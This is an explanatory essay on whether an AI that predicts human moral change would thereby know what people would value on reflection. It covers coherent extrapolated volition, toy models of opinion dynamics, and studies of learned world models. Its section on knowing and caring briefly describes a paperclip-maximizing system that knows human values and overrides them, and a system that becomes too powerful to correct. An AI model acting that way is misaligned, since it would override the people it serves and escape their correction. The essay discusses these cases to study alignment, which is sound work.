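# Predicting human moral deliberation and knowing what people would value on reflection

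## The claim that predicting moral argument reveals idealized values

The idealized values of a person or group are what they would endorse after reflecting under specified good conditions, such as full information, enough time and freedom from pressure. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be mistaken about what is right, or about what they themselves want, without appealing to an outside authority. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems whose goals fit what people want, would have a very capable system act on people's idealized values instead of their present ones.

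Such proposals depend on finding out what the idealized values are, and one argument holds that a system would learn this as a by-product of predicting people. A system that forecasts what people will say, judge or do is a *predictor*, whatever its own goals are. People argue about right and wrong and revise their morals, so a predictor has to forecast these changes too. According to the argument, a predictor that does this well will have learned where moral change leads. However, a predictor might forecast moral change accurately for decades without an accurate model of what people would value at the end of reflection.

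Predicting moral deliberation includes predicting ordinary changes of mind like this one. A man of fifty has eaten meat all his life. His daughter comes home from university a vegetarian, and they argue over dinner for most of a winter. At first he says that animals don't suffer the way people do. She gives him a book about pigs, and he grants that pigs suffer but says he buys from decent farms. Then he visits one of the farms. By spring he has given up pork, and a year later he eats no meat and thinks that eating it was wrong, not just unhealthy.

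A neighbour who had listened to those dinners might have forecast much of this. In December, she might have correctly predicted that he would drop pork before beef. But neither she nor he knows what he would think about eating animals if he knew every relevant fact, had heard the best case that farmers, philosophers and ecologists could make, and had as many years as he liked to think it over. He might go further and give up milk and eggs, or he might decide that painlessly killing a well-kept animal wrongs nobody and go back to eating some meat. The values at which a process of moral change settles, if it settles, are its *endpoint*, and the neighbour did not need to know his to be right about pork.

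### Coherent extrapolated volition and indirect normativity

Much of the later discussion starts from the proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his first example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, meaning that Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

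The diamond case corrects a factual error, and Yudkowsky extends the treatment to moral errors. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Suppose we could look inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and made up the rest. Suppose also that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes someday to hate nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. With some of the hatred removed, Fred would be horrified at his own plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition. This conclusion depends on predicting how Fred's moral outlook would develop, which is why prediction matters so much to the proposal.

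Applied to everyone, the idea becomes the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working this out and should act on it where the extrapolated wishes agree. In his sense of agreement, a strong and clear wish of a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of six tenths. A *reflection procedure* is the specified set of conditions and steps that are supposed to lead from present values to idealized ones. Yudkowsky calls his the "dynamic", and in 2004 he left it largely unspecified. In his description, the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces a volition.

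Yudkowsky argues against writing down good values directly because he expects moral growth to continue. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to those who practised it, and he expects some common practices of the present to look as bad to later generations. If programmers fixed values today, they would lock in those mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reach the same conclusion through a thought experiment in which an all-powerful genie will return in fifty years and enforce one moral theory, literally, across the universe. A genie told to maximize pleasure may fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single pleasant experience. One told to minimize human suffering may painlessly kill everyone. Since every theory that philosophers have offered seems to go wrong somewhere, Muehlhauser and Helm recommend starting from the values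 that people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. People can have desires they don't want, as when a woman craves cake and wishes she did not.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this wider strategy *indirect normativity* and presents it as a response to the problem that people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm list questions that the approach leaves open, including which procedure to use, whose values to feed into it, how far different people's values would converge, and whether any computer could carry it out. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*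 (2014), Bostrom lists coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for a first-best solution and grants that it may be very difficult to implement.

Yudkowsky allowed that the forecasts might fail. He uses *spread* for the degree to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* for the degree to which they contradict each other, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should stop guessing and call a programmer or shut itself down. He also considers that human moral judgment might depend on something no machine can copy. In that case, he writes, the attempt would fail early and harmlessly, once the procedure proved unable to predict human moral judgments. So the 2004 proposal already treats success at predicting moral judgment as necessary for finding idealized values, though the claim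 that it is also sufficient is stronger.

### The inference in five steps

The argument that a predictor would learn idealized values runs as follows, and each step answers to a different kind of evidence.

1. *A capable system must predict people.* What people do bears on almost any goal that a system could pursue among them. But a predictor with goals of its own has reason to work out only what repays the effort, and its *horizon* (how far ahead its forecasts reach) may be short. The test here is what such a system would gain from knowing people's future morals, and how far into the future.
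2. *People revise their morals by deliberating.* The record of public opinion tests this. A population's average view can also move by *cohort replacement*, in which older generations die and younger ones with other views take their place, and then nobody need have changed their mind.
3. *So a system that predicts people must model their deliberation.* What bears on this is how well forecasters have done with particular individuals, and whether they had to represent the reasons that moved them. The neighbour may have relied on nothing more than the man's softness towards his daughter.
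4. *Idealized values are where deliberation leads.* One doubt is whether real argument points the same way as argument under good conditions, since a forecaster would have to separate people's values from their errors. Another is whether it leads to one place. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds that nobody can forever aim to approximate an idealized self, because people also have to create themselves in the here and now.
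5. *So the system will know people's idealized values.* This depends on how a *one-step forecast*, a prediction of the next change from the present state, relates to the endpoint.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that idealized values are where deliberation leads, but it uses "deliberation" in two senses. A predictor is accurate about deliberation as it happens, among people who are tired, or loyal to a friend, or heard one side first. Idealized values are defined by deliberation under conditions that hardly anyone has ever met. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a simple proposal to ask a powerful AI what civilizations would think a thousand years from now and adopt the answer. The proposal fails because the AI's own presence would alter the outcome, and because if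 the AI did nothing, everyone might by then have altered their own brains and slipped by accident into permanent bliss. A correct forecast of that disaster would have no moral authority. Arbital's remedy is to specify which changes count, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better.

Accurately predicting the combined effect of facts, arguments, fatigue and loyalty on people does not establish that a predictor has learned how facts and arguments move them separately from the other two. A defender of the inference could reply that a good predictor may learn this, and could then predict how people would respond without the influence of fatigue and loyalty.

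### What "knowing" could mean

The conclusion that a system will "know" idealized values can be read as a much stronger or weaker claim. On the weakest reading, the system can forecast the next change in a person's values. The neighbour could do this, and anyone can check the forecast by waiting to see whether the man orders the pork.

A system might instead have the endpoint in the sense that it could compute it if asked, as a pocket calculator has the product of 48,317 and 9,204 before anybody presses the keys. To do this for moral endpoints, the system needs a model of the person that stays accurate under conditions unlike any it learned from, a specification of those conditions, and enough computing power to simulate the person under them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out the moral theory behind Yudkowsky's proposal, acknowledges that nobody can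 now run this process, and that the best a person could hope for is an approximation, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would run on a good model of that person's mind. Muehlhauser and Helm also ask whether anyone could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. Until someone has reflected under the specified conditions, there is no outcome against which to check the system's answer.

On the strongest reading, the system has already computed the endpoint of reflection and represents it in a form its other computations can use, like a calculator with the product on its display. A system that can compute the endpoint may not have done so, because computing takes resources and a predictor may never have a use for the result.

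Either kind of knowledge can exist without the other. The neighbour was right about pork but didn't know the endpoint. A system could know the endpoint and still be very bad at predicting whether the man will give up pork by Easter, which may depend on Sunday lunches at his mother's. Forecasting and knowing the endpoint use overlapping information, but a long run of correct forecasts is direct evidence only of the ability to forecast.

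### Knowing and caring

Even if the inference succeeds in its strongest form, and some system has a complete and correct account of humanity's idealized values, nothing follows about what the system will do with them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine could predict that people would object to its plans, now and after any amount of reflection, and use that prediction as information about obstacles. Arbital describes this machine as following whatever plan leads to the most paperclips, without making any mistake about what is right. A milder, human case is the good confidence trickster, who knows exactly what his victim will regret and cheats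 him anyway.

Programmers have to give a system its goal before it is clever, when neither they nor the system can say precisely what "what we would want on reflection" refers to. They therefore have to write, or train in, a stand-in. If the stand-in is slightly off, the system will pursue it more capably as it improves. Some people find this hard to accept for very intelligent machines. They think a system clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to see what its makers meant, so the makers need only tell it to do what they mean. The system will eventually understand what its makers meant better than they did, but too late to change its goal. An instruction to swap goals once it understands does not help, because somebody has to get the content of that instruction right at the start too.

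Even so, the knowledge would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to make idealized values a system's goal. Without it, a developer has to describe human values, or a procedure for finding them, from outside. If a system already represented those values accurately, the developer would instead have to locate that representation and connect the system's goals to it, which might still be very hard but is perhaps a smaller task. A system that could only compute the endpoint of reflection on request would be less useful, since the developer would have to put the question correctly, including the conditions of reflection. If a system could only forecast the next change in people's views, the only target it could provide would be their next opinion.

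The timing also matters. If an AI system developed a representation of idealized values while its makers could still inspect and retrain it, they could then train it to pursue those values. The representation would be of little use to them if it first appeared in a system too powerful to correct.

Anyone who thought they had found people's idealized values would also need a way to check. Asking those people whether the result looked right would not work, because it might appall them whether or not it was correct. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks the abolitionists might rejoice at the end of slavery, but that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. He considers having a single tolerant judge approve or reject the extrapolated outcome, but worries that this gives the past a veto over the future.

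### Procedural and substantive accounts

How much a forecast of the endpoint of reflection would settle also depends on what makes values correct. On a *procedural* account, idealized values are whatever the reflection procedure outputs, so there is no further fact for the output to match. On a *substantive* account, some values are correct regardless of what any procedure outputs.

The moral theory behind coherent extrapolated volition is procedural. Arbital defines what is right, for a given person at a given time, as the output of a very complicated function. The function starts from the person's current values, takes in arguments that might change their mind, and applies their own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a pattern of lights that hacked the brain. Arbital compares this to counting. Six apples on a table carry no label reading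 "six", but a person can still miscount them, and a drug that altered the person's count would not change the number of apples. Similarly, people can be wrong about morals and can learn better, and a pill that made someone want to commit murder would not make murder right, because "right" would still refer to the function that the person's actual mind picks out.

If this is correct, prediction can yield moral knowledge. Arbital gives an example that fits the man at the dinner table. If a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. Such an AI could have given the man his answer in December, before the winter of arguments. But the AI must be both intelligent and trustworthy, and a predictor with its own goals may not be trustworthy.

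On a substantive account, the same report describes only where the man's thinking would go. Drawing a conclusion about the ethics of eating cows requires a further premise, that thinking of this kind tends towards the truth. Success at prediction cannot establish that premise, because a predictor only has to match what people come to think. It would score just as well on a species whose reflections led it steadily away from the truth. *Superintelligence* contains an alternative to extrapolation that suits the substantive view better, which is to give the AI the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its superior intellect to find out what that is. Such a system would need to do moral philosophy. It could use forecasts of human opinion as evidence, but, as with a poll of experts, the quality of that evidence would depend on the people whose opinions were forecast.

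Yudkowsky tried to allow for both views. He argued that if some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that anyone who listens with an open mind must follow it, then extrapolating people's reasoning will arrive at it, so the procedural approach would not miss it. He thought it quite unlikely that any such unifying theory exists. The argument covers moral truths that people would recognise on reflection, but not truths that no amount of human reflection would reach, and those who hold the substantive view usually want to leave room for such truths.

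The philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument is a standard objection to procedural accounts. Someone can sensibly ask, "Granted that I would endorse this after reflection, is it good?" If "good" simply meant "what I would endorse after reflection", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Arbital replies that the two can be the same thing without being obviously the same, and that it may take a long argument to see that they are. This is a fair reply, but it removes an objection without giving a positive reason to accept the procedural account. Prediction does not help here either, because the two sides can agree on every forecast and still disagree about what it means.

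Even someone who accepts the procedural account has to say which procedure counts. The man might reflect for ten years alone with a library, or for ten years in conversation with farmers, slaughterhouse workers and his daughter. A perfect predictor could give an answer for each case, and the answers might differ. Its accuracy would not show which answer represents his idealized values. Arbital concedes that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to be value-laden. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes about how to extrapolate them decide the matter, so that the procedure could rewrite itself. But finding out those wishes already requires some procedure, and he accepts that the programmers have to choose the first one.

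## From forecasting the next change to finding the endpoint

The neighbour forecast the man's views one step at a time, but his idealized values lie at the end of a long run of steps. A little mathematics shows how the two are related. Let x(t) stand for the state of someone's moral views in year t, and u(t) for what they meet during that year, such as arguments, books, farm visits and quarrels. A rule f turns these into the next year's views:

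x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

For the man at the dinner table, x represents which animals he is willing to eat and why. In the first winter, u includes his daughter's arguments and the book about pigs. The rule f represents everything about him that determines how he responds, including his softness towards his daughter. The notation also works for a population, with x as the share of people who accept some moral view.

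A one-step forecast applies f once, to the man's current views and the inputs he is likely to meet next. To find the endpoint, a forecaster has to apply f indefinitely, using each year's result as the next year's starting point. The endpoint therefore depends on how the man would respond in every state he passes through, including states nobody like him has yet been in.

The man's idealized values also come from f, but under a sequence of inputs that a reflection procedure specifies and nobody has ever lived through. A forecaster could therefore know exactly what values the man will end up with and still not know what he would value on reflection.

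### Three populations that start alike

Suppose that half a population accepts the view that eating meat is wrong. Every year a fixed share c of the non-accepters convert, and a fixed share d of the accepters lapse. If x is the share who accept the view, then

x(t+1) = x(t) + c(1 − x(t)) − d·x(t)

The inputs don't appear in this equation because every year is alike in this example. In model A, 1% of non-accepters convert each year and 0.1% of accepters lapse. In the first year, conversion adds 0.5 percentage points and lapsing removes 0.05, so acceptance rises from 50% to 50.45%. It keeps rising until as many people lapse as convert, which happens when c(1 − x) = d·x. The endpoint is therefore c/(c + d), which for model A is 0.01/0.011, or 90.9%.

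Model B differs from A only in its lapse rate, which is 0.3%. In model C, people change their minds in both directions ten times as fast as in A.

| Model | Convert each year | Lapse each year | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 300 years | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | 50.45% | 54.3% | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| B | 1% | 0.3% | 50.35% | 53.3% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 54.5% | 78.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

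The later columns can be calculated directly because the distance to the endpoint shrinks by the same factor, 1 − c − d, each year. In A that factor is 0.989, so over ten years the distance shrinks to 0.989¹⁰, or about 0.895, of its starting value. A starts 40.9 points below its endpoint, so after ten years it is 36.6 points below.

Forecasts based on A and B would differ by a tenth of a percentage point next year and by one point after ten years, although their endpoints differ by 14 points. A poll would need about a million respondents for the one-year gap to reach two standard errors. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, and A and B would take about 33 years to differ by that much.

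A and C share an endpoint, but C is four points ahead of A after one year and 24 points ahead after ten. If the world followed A, someone who believed B would forecast very well for decades despite having the wrong endpoint, while someone who believed C would forecast very badly despite having the right one. So at short horizons, knowing the right endpoint is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting well.

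This happens because the forecast and the endpoint depend on the two rates differently. From a starting point of 50%, the first year's change is half of c − d, while the endpoint depends only on the ratio of c to d. Raising the lapse rate from 0.1% to 0.3% barely changes the difference, but it cuts the ratio from 10 to about 3.3. Multiplying both rates by ten makes the first year's change ten times as large without changing the ratio. Lapses are rare in all three models, and a forecaster can almost ignore them for years, but their rate helps determine where the population settles.

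By year 300, however, B is 13 points below A, so a predictor scored on its forecasts for that year would have to get the endpoint nearly right. Whether any predictor gains by being accurate so far ahead is a separate question. Real data are also much worse than in this example, because surveys of moral opinion provide only a few decades of noisy answers and the rates may change.

### How far a small error can grow

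The same mathematics gives the inference some support. If the process *contracts*, a forecaster who gets every step nearly right can be wrong about the endpoint only by a limited amount. A process contracts if f always brings two different states closer together. In A, two populations that start ten points apart are 9.89 points apart a year later. The contraction factor L is the largest fraction of a gap that can remain after one step, here 0.989.

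Let f be the true rule, with endpoint x\*, and let g be the forecaster's rule, with endpoint y\*. Suppose that from any starting state, one step of g differs from one step of f by at most e. An endpoint is a state that its own rule leaves unchanged, so x\* = f(x\*) and y\* = g(y\*). Now compare both with f(y\*), which is where the true process would go in one step from the forecaster's endpoint:

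|x\* − y\*| ≤ |f(x\*) − f(y\*)| + |f(y\*) − g(y\*)| ≤ L·|x\* − y\*| + e

The first term is at most L·|x\* − y\*| because f contracts, and the second is a one-step error, so it is at most e. Subtracting L·|x\* − y\*| from both sides and dividing by 1 − L gives

|x\* − y\*| ≤ e/(1 − L)

The bound holds for A and B. One step of A differs from one step of B by 0.002x, which is largest when everybody accepts the view, so e is 0.002. The bound is therefore 0.002/0.011, or about 0.18, and the actual gap between the endpoints is 0.14. The bound is loose because it uses the largest error, while the derivation only needs the error at the forecaster's endpoint. At B's endpoint of 76.9%, that error is about 0.00154, and dividing it by 0.011 gives 0.14.

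The bound is less useful to a real forecaster than it looks. It multiplies the one-step error by 91 in A but by only 9 in C, so the endpoint is hardest to estimate where opinion moves slowly. Slow-moving opinion is also the easiest to forecast a year ahead. In A, a forecaster who always predicted no change would be off by less than half a point in the first year.

A second difficulty is that e has to cover every state, including those the population hasn't reached. At 50%, where the population is now, A and B differ by only 0.001 in one step. Putting that figure into the formula would wrongly imply that the endpoints lie within 0.09 of each other. A track record measures the error only in states people have already been in, but the formula also needs the error near an endpoint that nobody has reached.

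Mathematicians have extended this bound from two views to many. If people move between a fixed set of views at fixed rates, the process is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that when people can get from every view to every other, exactly one set of shares stays constant over time, and gives an exact formula for how far those shares move when the rates change. However, *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that bounds on the gap between two chains' long-run shares need not come close to the true gap, even as the chains become nearly identical.

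### Two possible endpoints

A contracting process has only one endpoint, wherever it starts. Moral change might instead show *path dependence*, in which the endpoint depends on the order or kind of influences that people meet on the way. Suppose people take up the view about meat more readily when enough others already hold it, and drop it when too few do:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2·x(t)(1 − x(t))(x(t) − θ)

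Here θ is a tipping point. Acceptance that starts above θ grows until everybody holds the view, and acceptance that starts below it shrinks until nobody does. An endpoint's *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it, so this population has two basins, separated by θ.

Suppose again that 50% of people accept the view, and that one forecaster believes θ is 49% while another believes it is 51%. The first predicts 50.05% for next year and 50.6% in ten years. The second predicts 49.95% and 49.4%. Their predictions differ by a tenth of a point for next year, as those of the believers in A and B did, and by a little over a point for the tenth year. But the first forecaster expects everyone to accept the view eventually, and the second expects no one to.

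The derivation of the bound fails here because it relies on contraction. Near the tipping point, the gap between two populations grows by about 5% a year, so L is 1.05 and dividing by 1 − L gives a negative bound, which is meaningless. More accurate one-step forecasts would narrow the uncertainty about θ, but they would leave unclear which endpoint a population within the remaining range would reach.

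Even a forecaster who knows that θ is exactly 50% has to know what will happen to people, and when, to predict where acceptance will end up. Suppose acceptance starts at 50%, a documentary about slaughterhouses will add two points, and a scandal in the vegetarian movement will remove two. If the documentary comes first, acceptance rises to 52% and drifts up to about 53.3% over ten years. The scandal then lowers it to 51.3%, and from there it climbs to 100%. If the scandal comes first and the documentary ten years later, acceptance falls to 48%, drifts down to about 46.7%, rises to 48.7% after the documentary, and then falls to zero. Order also matters for idealized values, because a reflection procedure that presents every argument still has to present them in some order. Evidence about convergence is needed to tell whether real moral views have tipping points.

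Data from one basin may also contain very little information about another. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that learn the rule of a changing system from recordings of it. The paper proves that when a flexible method has no built-in assumptions about the rule, infinitely many models can fit the observed basin perfectly and still be wrong about the others. It also tests three leading methods on the Duffing system, an oscillator that can settle in either of two states. The researchers trained each method 50 times on four recordings from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but failed on the other.

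More recordings from the same basin did not help, but recordings from both basins quickly did. Göring and colleagues then took models that already reproduced both basins accurately and trained them further on only one. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error on the one used for training barely changed. Their systems are far simpler than people, but the same problem would arise if the conditions of ideal reflection led people into a region that no record of human moral change covers.

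### Learning the mechanism

A defender of the inference can reply that these forecasters all fitted a trend, and that a better forecaster would learn the mechanism. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load no bridge has carried, because they know how steel responds to force. If a system learned f itself, meaning how people respond to each kind of input, it could apply f to inputs that have never occurred, including those of ideal reflection.

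This is a strong reply, and Göring and colleagues have a theorem that supports it. If a learning method's list of candidate terms includes the right ones, a single recording from one basin is usually enough to recover the whole system, including its other basins. In their Duffing example, a method with the right list generalized to both basins, but when they removed one term, the model was accurate only near its data. They think researchers studying complex systems like the brain or the climate will seldom have the right list.

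People's minds raise a further problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the available data could single out one answer, even in unlimited quantity. In model A, the same rates of conversion and lapsing can lead to different endpoints, depending on why people convert and lapse. In one version, arguments persuade only a twentieth of the 1% who convert each year (0.05%), and the rest convert to fit in with friends. Everyone who lapses has met a good counterargument. Without social pressure, conversion would fall to 0.05% a year while lapsing stayed at 0.1%, so the endpoint would be 0.05/0.15, or 33%. In another version, arguments persuade everyone who converts, and everyone who lapses does so because they find vegetarian cooking a nuisance. Without the nuisance, nobody would lapse and the endpoint would be 100%.

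Both versions produce exactly the figures in the table every year, as long as ordinary conditions last. So a forecaster with a perfect record and the correct actual endpoint of 90.9% might have no idea whether people would accept the view on reflection.

Ordinary conditions do vary from person to person, however. Some people hear the arguments but have no vegetarian friends, and others have vegetarian friends but never hear the arguments. A system that followed enough people of both sorts could tell the two versions apart. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a large set of changes in its circumstances must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of what causes what. By this result, a predictor that had to forecast people's morals under many kinds of upheaval would have to distinguish the effects of pressure from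 those of argument.

The reply therefore works for a predictor that faces enough variety, but it is weaker for one that only has to forecast people who live roughly as they do now. Some conditions of ideal reflection, such as having centuries to think, are also ones that no predictor could have learned from.

### What capable agents have to learn

The best formal support for the idea that capable systems learn mechanisms comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

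In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to the next state with a fixed probability. A world model approximates these one-step probabilities, so it corresponds to f. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and a goal's depth n is its number of sub-goals. The agent only needs to be competent, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

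The proof sets the agent a series of either-or choices. Imagine a coin of unknown bias, and an agent that must bet, before 100 tosses, on either "at most k heads" or "more than k heads". A competent agent bets on "more" when k is small and on "at most" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 30, the coin lands heads about 30% of the time, and an observer has learned this without looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues do the same with goals. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

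√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. A test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model's average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

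They also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly among next-step goals while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. As with A and B, success at one step places little constraint on the rest.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the rare transitions that can determine where moral deliberation ends. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may never have to learn transitions with a low probability. Lapsing in model A is one of these, and it determines the endpoint. With P = 0.001 and an agent at least half as successful as the best possible one, the formula guarantees an error below 0.001 only for goals of about 4,000 successive steps. An error of 0.001 is half the difference between the lapse rates of A and B. An agent might learn the rate more precisely than the theorem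 requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. Nobody observes the full state of another person's mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the full-observation requirement and allows agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof refer to the real, hidden states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it can observe. A system whose goal is to get people to buy something, vote for something or leave it alone needs only to affect what they visibly do, and could often succeed without knowing their reasons.

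Agents are also usually good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent lacks the required competence, some false model of the environment fits its behaviour as well as the true one, so the behaviour does not identify the true model. Richens and colleagues show that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment. If two things always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which. Arguments and social pressure often arrive together, as they did at the man's dinner table, but ideal reflection would separate them.

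### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and applies to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this case, where the mechanism is known, to look for a gap between prediction and mechanism. It tested whether a model trained only to predict positions would arrive at Newton's law.

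They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on this data. It predicted the next position in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

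The researchers then trained the transformer a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should pick this up easily, because the law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance. The transformer's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. To see what rule it was following, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a single mass and ignored the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time, so the task was feasible. The researchers got much the same result with a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

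A second experiment used the board game Othello, and its result is perhaps closer to the moral case. The researchers trained several kinds of network on transcripts of games, and the networks' top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. Yet when the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same set of moves legal. It had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. Similarly, a predictor of moral behaviour could treat two vegetarians as alike because both will order the lentils, even though only one of them would go back to eating meat after hearing the best arguments.

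These experiments show that a model can predict very well without learning the mechanism, but not that this usually happens. The transformer was small by current standards, and the method can only test for a law the researchers specify in advance. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) also traces part of the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network at first treated these bins as unrelated symbols, and it never fully learned which ones were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training, then varied how many past positions the network could see.

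When given only the last two positions, the network developed an almost exact internal representation of the gravitational force (an R² of about 0.999). When given a hundred, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly but the force less well, at about 0.9. So a general-purpose network can learn Newton's law, but whether it does depends on how its designers set it up. The networks given more positions made better long-range predictions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a chain of force calculations. If the researchers had chosen among their networks by forecasting accuracy alone, they would have picked the ones that represented the ellipse better than the force.

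An ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path while conditions stay the same, but it can't predict what the planet would do if the sun suddenly doubled in mass. Questions about people's idealized values are of the second kind. Liu and colleagues call prediction necessary but not sufficient for this kind of understanding, and suspect that a system can handle cases wholly unlike its training data only if it grasps the mechanism. They used a simplified version of the original task, and could look for the force inside the network only because they already knew its formula. Nobody has such a formula for how people revise their morals, so a researcher running the same check on a moral predictor would not know what to look for.

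## How public moral opinion has been forecast

For whole populations, however, researchers have proposed a formula for moral change and used it to make forecasts that later surveys can check. The formula comes from *moral argument theory*, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling published in 2015 to explain why American opinion on moral questions has grown more liberal for decades. Most forecasts of opinion extend a past trend, but this theory starts from the reasons people accept, so it is a good case for asking whether someone who can forecast public opinion has also learned where moral argument leads.

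### Reasons that work on everybody

The theory builds on research into the reasons people give for moral judgements. Almost everybody cares whether an act harms someone, treats someone unfairly or takes away someone's freedom. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals mostly don't. So an opinion can win converts in both camps if people can defend it by pointing to harm, but only among conservatives if they can defend it only by pointing to purity. An opinion's *argument advantage* is how much better people can justify it than its opposite by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. Eriksson and Strimling claim that the opinion with the advantage gains ground, and does so faster when the advantage is larger.

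Researchers measure an opinion's argument advantage by survey. Participants answer a moral question yes or no, then tick the reasons that support their answer on a list of generic ones, such as "someone acts unfairly", and the reasons that an opponent would give. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) illustrates the scoring with four kinds of argument, counting violence separately from other harm. If a participant thinks that fairness and harm support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score over all participants and can range from −1 to 1. On 27 questions from an American election survey, the averages ran from −0.24 to 0.28.

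Liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.92. People who disagree about abortion can still agree on which reasons each side will offer, so the measure doesn't simply record participants' own opinions.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the theory as a model with two groups. A share q of the population is liberal and the rest is conservative. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, c the share of conservatives who hold it, and m = ql + (1 − q)c the share in the whole population. In each time step, a person has a small chance d of hearing an argument for the opinion of somebody picked at random. If that opinion differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability s in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but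 abandons it with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. This gives

l(t+1) − l(t) = ds[(1 − l)m − (1 − a)·l(1 − m)]

c(t+1) − c(t) = ds[(1 − c)m − c(1 − m)] = dsq(l − c)

In each first bracket, the first term counts people who adopt the advantaged opinion and the second counts people who drop it. Suppose that half the population is liberal, a is ½, ds is 0.1, and both groups start evenly split. After one step, 51.25% of liberals hold the advantaged opinion, because the kind of argument made for it persuades them more. The conservative share hasn't changed, because conservatives heard both sides equally often and both sides persuade them equally well. In the next step, 0.06% of conservatives switch to the advantaged opinion because they now hear it slightly more often than its opposite.

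Adding the two equations, weighted by the size of each group, gives a simple rule for the whole population:

m(t+1) − m(t) = dsqa·l(1 − m)

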